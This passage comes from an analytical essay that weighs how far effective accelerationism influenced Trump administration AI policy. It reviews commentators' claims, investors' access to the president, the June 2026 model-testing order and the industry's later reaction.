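Trump's position was still unclear in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Five days later Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both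 companies were holding those models back, though no federal law required them to.

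## What supporters and critics say effective accelerationism achieved

Writers disagree about how much e/acc influenced Trump's AI policy. Some think its ideas took over the government. Others think it gave officials some useful phrases, made investors' self-interest sound respectable, or hardly mattered because Trump does what he likes. Many of these writers shift between claiming that a policy resembles e/acc and claiming that e/acc caused it, without saying so. Resemblance is fairly easy to show by comparing documents, but showing causation requires evidence that somebody decided differently because of e/acc.

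### E/acc as the government's ideology

Even before Trump took office, some people expected e/acc to shape policy. When OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, many people in the technology industry saw this as a victory for e/acc over effective altruism, and some e/acc sympathisers went on to support Trump. But people around Trump were also reading other manifestos. Shortly before the election, Ivanka Trump praised *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wanted the US government to take charge of building superhuman AI before China could, nearly the opposite of what Verdon wanted.

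Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, makes the boldest claim, calling Trump "a vehicle for techno-accelerationism" who may not know it. His evidence includes Andreessen's manifesto, Verdon's remark about trying to "solve culture by engineering", and DOGE's attempts to replace officials with AI. This shows that people near Trump had ideas like e/acc's, but not that the ideas led to any particular decision. Guessing at motives, Metcalf says the best explanation for cuts to biomedical research is a belief that AI will soon replace most scientists, but he names nobody who held that belief and made the cuts. Republicans' quarrel with universities would explain the cuts at least as well.

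Metcalf also defines accelerationism very broadly, as hastening the collapse of existing institutions. His definition covers Verdon, racist militias, and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a chief executive to rule America as a monarch. Almost any disruptive policy would count as accelerationism by that standard.

Goldman is more careful, though she also moves from noting that policy resembles accelerationist ideas to implying that those ideas caused it. She called the launch of the AI Action Plan a "victory lap" for accelerationists and wrote that the worldview in Andreessen's manifesto had "almost entirely displaced" the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. But many of those people would have lost their influence under any Republican president. Her prediction was better. She expected that if safety advocates recovered, it would be because something went wrong and the public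 pushed back, not because they won a philosophical argument. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model nine months later partly bore her out.

In late 2025, Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* described AI policy as "in the hands of accelerationists". That was true of advisers like Sacks. But the article argued that Trump would act against state AI laws because his billionaire backers wanted him to, and they could have wanted that without having any philosophy of progress.

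Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, looks at a wider set of beliefs and complains that fringe ideas from the technology industry are now treated as settled fact in mainstream discussion, especially the idea that AI is the most transformative technology ever and that people can only adapt to it. She describes how SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 partly on the promise of superhuman AI. She is probably right that the belief has spread. But e/acc can't be credited with spreading it, because many AI safety researchers also expect AI to transform the world, which is why they worry about it. Some people will also have come to believe it by watching the models improve.

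The best objection to all these writers is that the accelerationists' influence faded when the models became dangerous enough. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* makes this argument about the June 2026 order on testing. Accelerationists had the most sympathetic administration they could hope for and direct access to the president, but "what the models could do mattered more". Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed fears of catastrophic risk, was now urging Congress to address it, and the industry's super PAC had begun to endorse regulation. According to Techdirt, Dean Ball similarly attributes that summer's restrictions to AI becoming so capable that, in his view, the doomers' fears are coming true.

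Transformer overstates its case when it says the loudest opponents of regulation thought models would never become this powerful. The criticism is fair to Horowitz, who said in 2024 that nobody had built anything on the way to a sentient model, but not to Verdon, who expected AI to become far more powerful than Mythos and worried about who would control it.

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS saw the same order as a win for accelerationists and wrote that technology executives had "astonishing sway" over the White House. Their evidence concerns executives' access to the president and does not show whether e/acc influenced those executives.

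### E/acc as a source of words and enemies

Other writers explain the policy in ways that suggest e/acc contributed little beyond language. According to Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), Trump's officials treat American technological leadership as a matter of national security, which lets them call any slowdown dangerous. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) describes competition with China as a bipartisan project. It notes that Anthropic had long urged the government to treat trade and industrial policy as national security issues, and argues that the company and the White House are less divided than they seem.

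Conservatives also had reasons to dislike Biden's AI order that did not depend on e/acc. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called for the order's repeal the week before Trump took office. In AEI's *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), he complained that it imposed one set of rules on everyone, threatened innovation and invited regulatory capture.

E/acc's clearest contribution to the government's language may be its choice of enemy. The New Atlantis observed in early 2024 that e/acc was surer of what it opposed, AI safety and effective altruism, than of what it supported. In September 2026 the administration ran a pro-AI internet meme campaign. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that it cast effective altruists as the enemy. Most voters had probably never heard of effective altruists. Critics told Forlini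 (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

This is still only a resemblance, and Republicans had other reasons to dislike effective altruists. Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most famous donor, had given large sums to Democrats before a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. By 2026 the Pentagon was also in court against Anthropic, a company with many ties to effective altruism. Someone in the government could have decided to treat effective altruists as an enemy without any influence from e/acc.

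Treating e/acc as mere vocabulary ignores the fact that words can change what people do. Basu found that people inside AI laboratories feared that warnings about catastrophe would become a sign of opposition to Trump. If that happens, a Republican senator might vote against a testing rule he would otherwise support because he associates its supporters with opposition to Trump. National security also doesn't fully explain the policies of 2025, since Biden's officials feared China too and still wanted safety tests.

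### E/acc as a cover for access and profit

Mike Masnick, who founded Techdirt, thinks Andreessen and Horowitz mainly wanted access to power. In *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (Techdirt, May 2026), he said the administration kept scrapping Biden's policies, discovering that it needed them, and replacing them with worse ones. By the end of June, the government had restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two investors had said they backed Trump to prevent this kind of restriction, and Masnick could find no sign that they regretted it.

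His best evidence comes from Jason Calacanis, the moderator of the "All-In" podcast. Tim Miller of The Bulwark, a news site critical of Trump, asked Calacanis why investors had been so angry with Biden, who had not even raised their taxes. "Because Biden didn't return their calls," Calacanis answered. He said business people like making deals and will put up with flattering a president if it gets them a meeting where they can ask for help and object to regulations.

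That explanation undermines Masnick's conclusion that the investors' complaints were never about policy. If they value access because it lets them change regulations, they care about policy as well as access. Calacanis also said he was describing other people's beliefs, not his own. His main example was Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, who has no known connection with e/acc.

The investors' silence doesn't prove much either, because someone who hated the June restrictions might still decide that criticising Trump would make them harder to lift. Techdirt itself reports that Meta, where Andreessen sits on the board, was the only leading American developer that refused to let officials vet its models, which reportedly made the administration furious.

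The restrictions were also bad for business, so investors who cared only about money had good reason to object. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Ball's explanation that frontier models are very expensive to train and that a developer earns back much of the cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

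O'Farrell (2026), a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz who knows the people involved, made a related accusation in the New York Times in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. But his accusation is about the political use of money, and people also spend money on causes they believe in. In 2020, long before he had any reason to want favours from Trump on AI, Andreessen was writing about America's failure to build things.

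### Trump's own instincts

Basu asks how an 80-year-old populist who avoids email became such an enthusiast for AI. He thinks the industry's story about AI is "almost perfectly calibrated to Trump's instincts". The story includes a race that America is winning, huge buildings, a rising stock market and rich men competing for the president's attention. After September 2026 it also included experts telling Trump to stop. In this account, advisers succeed when they ask for something Trump already likes, and e/acc's arguments matter very little.

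This explains Trump's enthusiasm better than it explains his policies. A president who likes big buildings will probably want data centres, but he may have no opinion on whether developers should release model weights, so someone else has to decide such details. Basu himself wrote a week later that Sacks had helped build the original agenda around the idea that China, not catastrophe, was the main threat. If Sacks shaped the story to suit Trump, its appeal to Trump is evidence of Sacks's skill as well as Trump's instincts.

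The June order is hard to explain on this view. Trump disliked the idea enough to cancel the signing, but his aides still got him to sign almost the same text twelve days later. Basu could reply that fear of a disastrous cyberattack is also an instinct, but if instinct explains both decisions so easily, it is no use for predicting the next one.

### What accelerationists said themselves

Andreessen was delighted with the 2024 election. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said he had been spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping with policy. He also said that Biden's officials had told him in spring 2024 not to bother funding AI startups, because the government would allow only two or three big companies and would control them closely. This is his own recollection of private meetings, but the future he described is almost exactly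 the one Verdon had warned about.

In an interview with Reason the same month, Verdon and his hosts spent about six minutes on AI under Trump and three times as long on a possible arms race with China, which his *Notes* had hardly mentioned. They also discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the constitutional right to bear arms. It would protect people's access to AI from any government, including Trump's.

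Verdon has published little about whether his movement succeeded in Washington. Hsu's later interview with him, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, was recorded for a documentary and covered physics, the case for a pause and the centralisation of power by "doomers", but none of its chapter titles mentions Trump. Verdon and bayeslord also don't seem to have claimed credit for the AI Action Plan, although it gave accelerationists more of what they wanted than any earlier federal document. Most of the people celebrating at its launch were investors, executives and officials.

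In 2025, some observers already thought the movement had made a bad bargain. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied e/acc's favourite insult, "decel", to Trump, whom the movement's supporters had helped elect. Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"* gives the reasons as tariffs that hurt technology companies and a brain drain. The argument is fairly strong if acceleration means faster technological progress in general, as it does in Andreessen's manifesto, because a country that makes imported equipment more expensive and drives away scientists will probably invent less. It is weaker for AI regulation, where Trump was then doing most of what accelerationists asked. Counting Musk as an effective accelerationist is also a loose use of the term, since he has warned about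 AI for years.

The restrictions of June 2026 gave the "decel president" argument much better evidence than it had at first. Andreessen responded that month with a satirical post on X. According to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, he joked that earlier American regulators would have banned the horse-drawn carriage. He also pretended to praise regulation for creating a large compliance industry. He set the case for freedom against the case for safety without reaching a conclusion. The post was milder than his earlier argument, as recalled by Transformer, that regulating frontier AI would bring tyranny beyond anything the Communists or Fascists had imagined.

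Other accelerationists were blunter. Sacks wrote on X that Trump had been right a year earlier to pursue a strategy of innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He still praised the president while blaming the policy. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) cited a Politico report that AI executives who had supported deregulation now thought Trump's improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

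Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* had noted the accelerationists' "declining influence" even before the restrictions. It blamed their message about getting rich and beating China, which had appealed to few people outside venture capital. Leicht thought the early strategy of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, had also helped its opponents by pushing supporters of regulation to unite and begin forming an alliance with populists.

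By October many founders and investors were happy again. At Tech Week in San Francisco they praised Trump for letting AI companies police themselves, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News. Nobody had repealed the June order, but the 308-word accord that the big laboratories had just signed with Trump contained no binding rules. At one Andreessen Horowitz event, a speaker pointed to a $1 trillion defence budget, with $13.5 billion of it for AI and autonomous systems. Founders there expected the hands-off approach to raise profits for companies selling AI for defence and security.

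These founders are accelerationists, but there is no sign that most of them belong to e/acc. Verdon had wanted to prevent any one government from controlling powerful AI, whereas they hoped to sell it to a government. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told AP that week that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that new generations of models were now arriving within weeks of each other.
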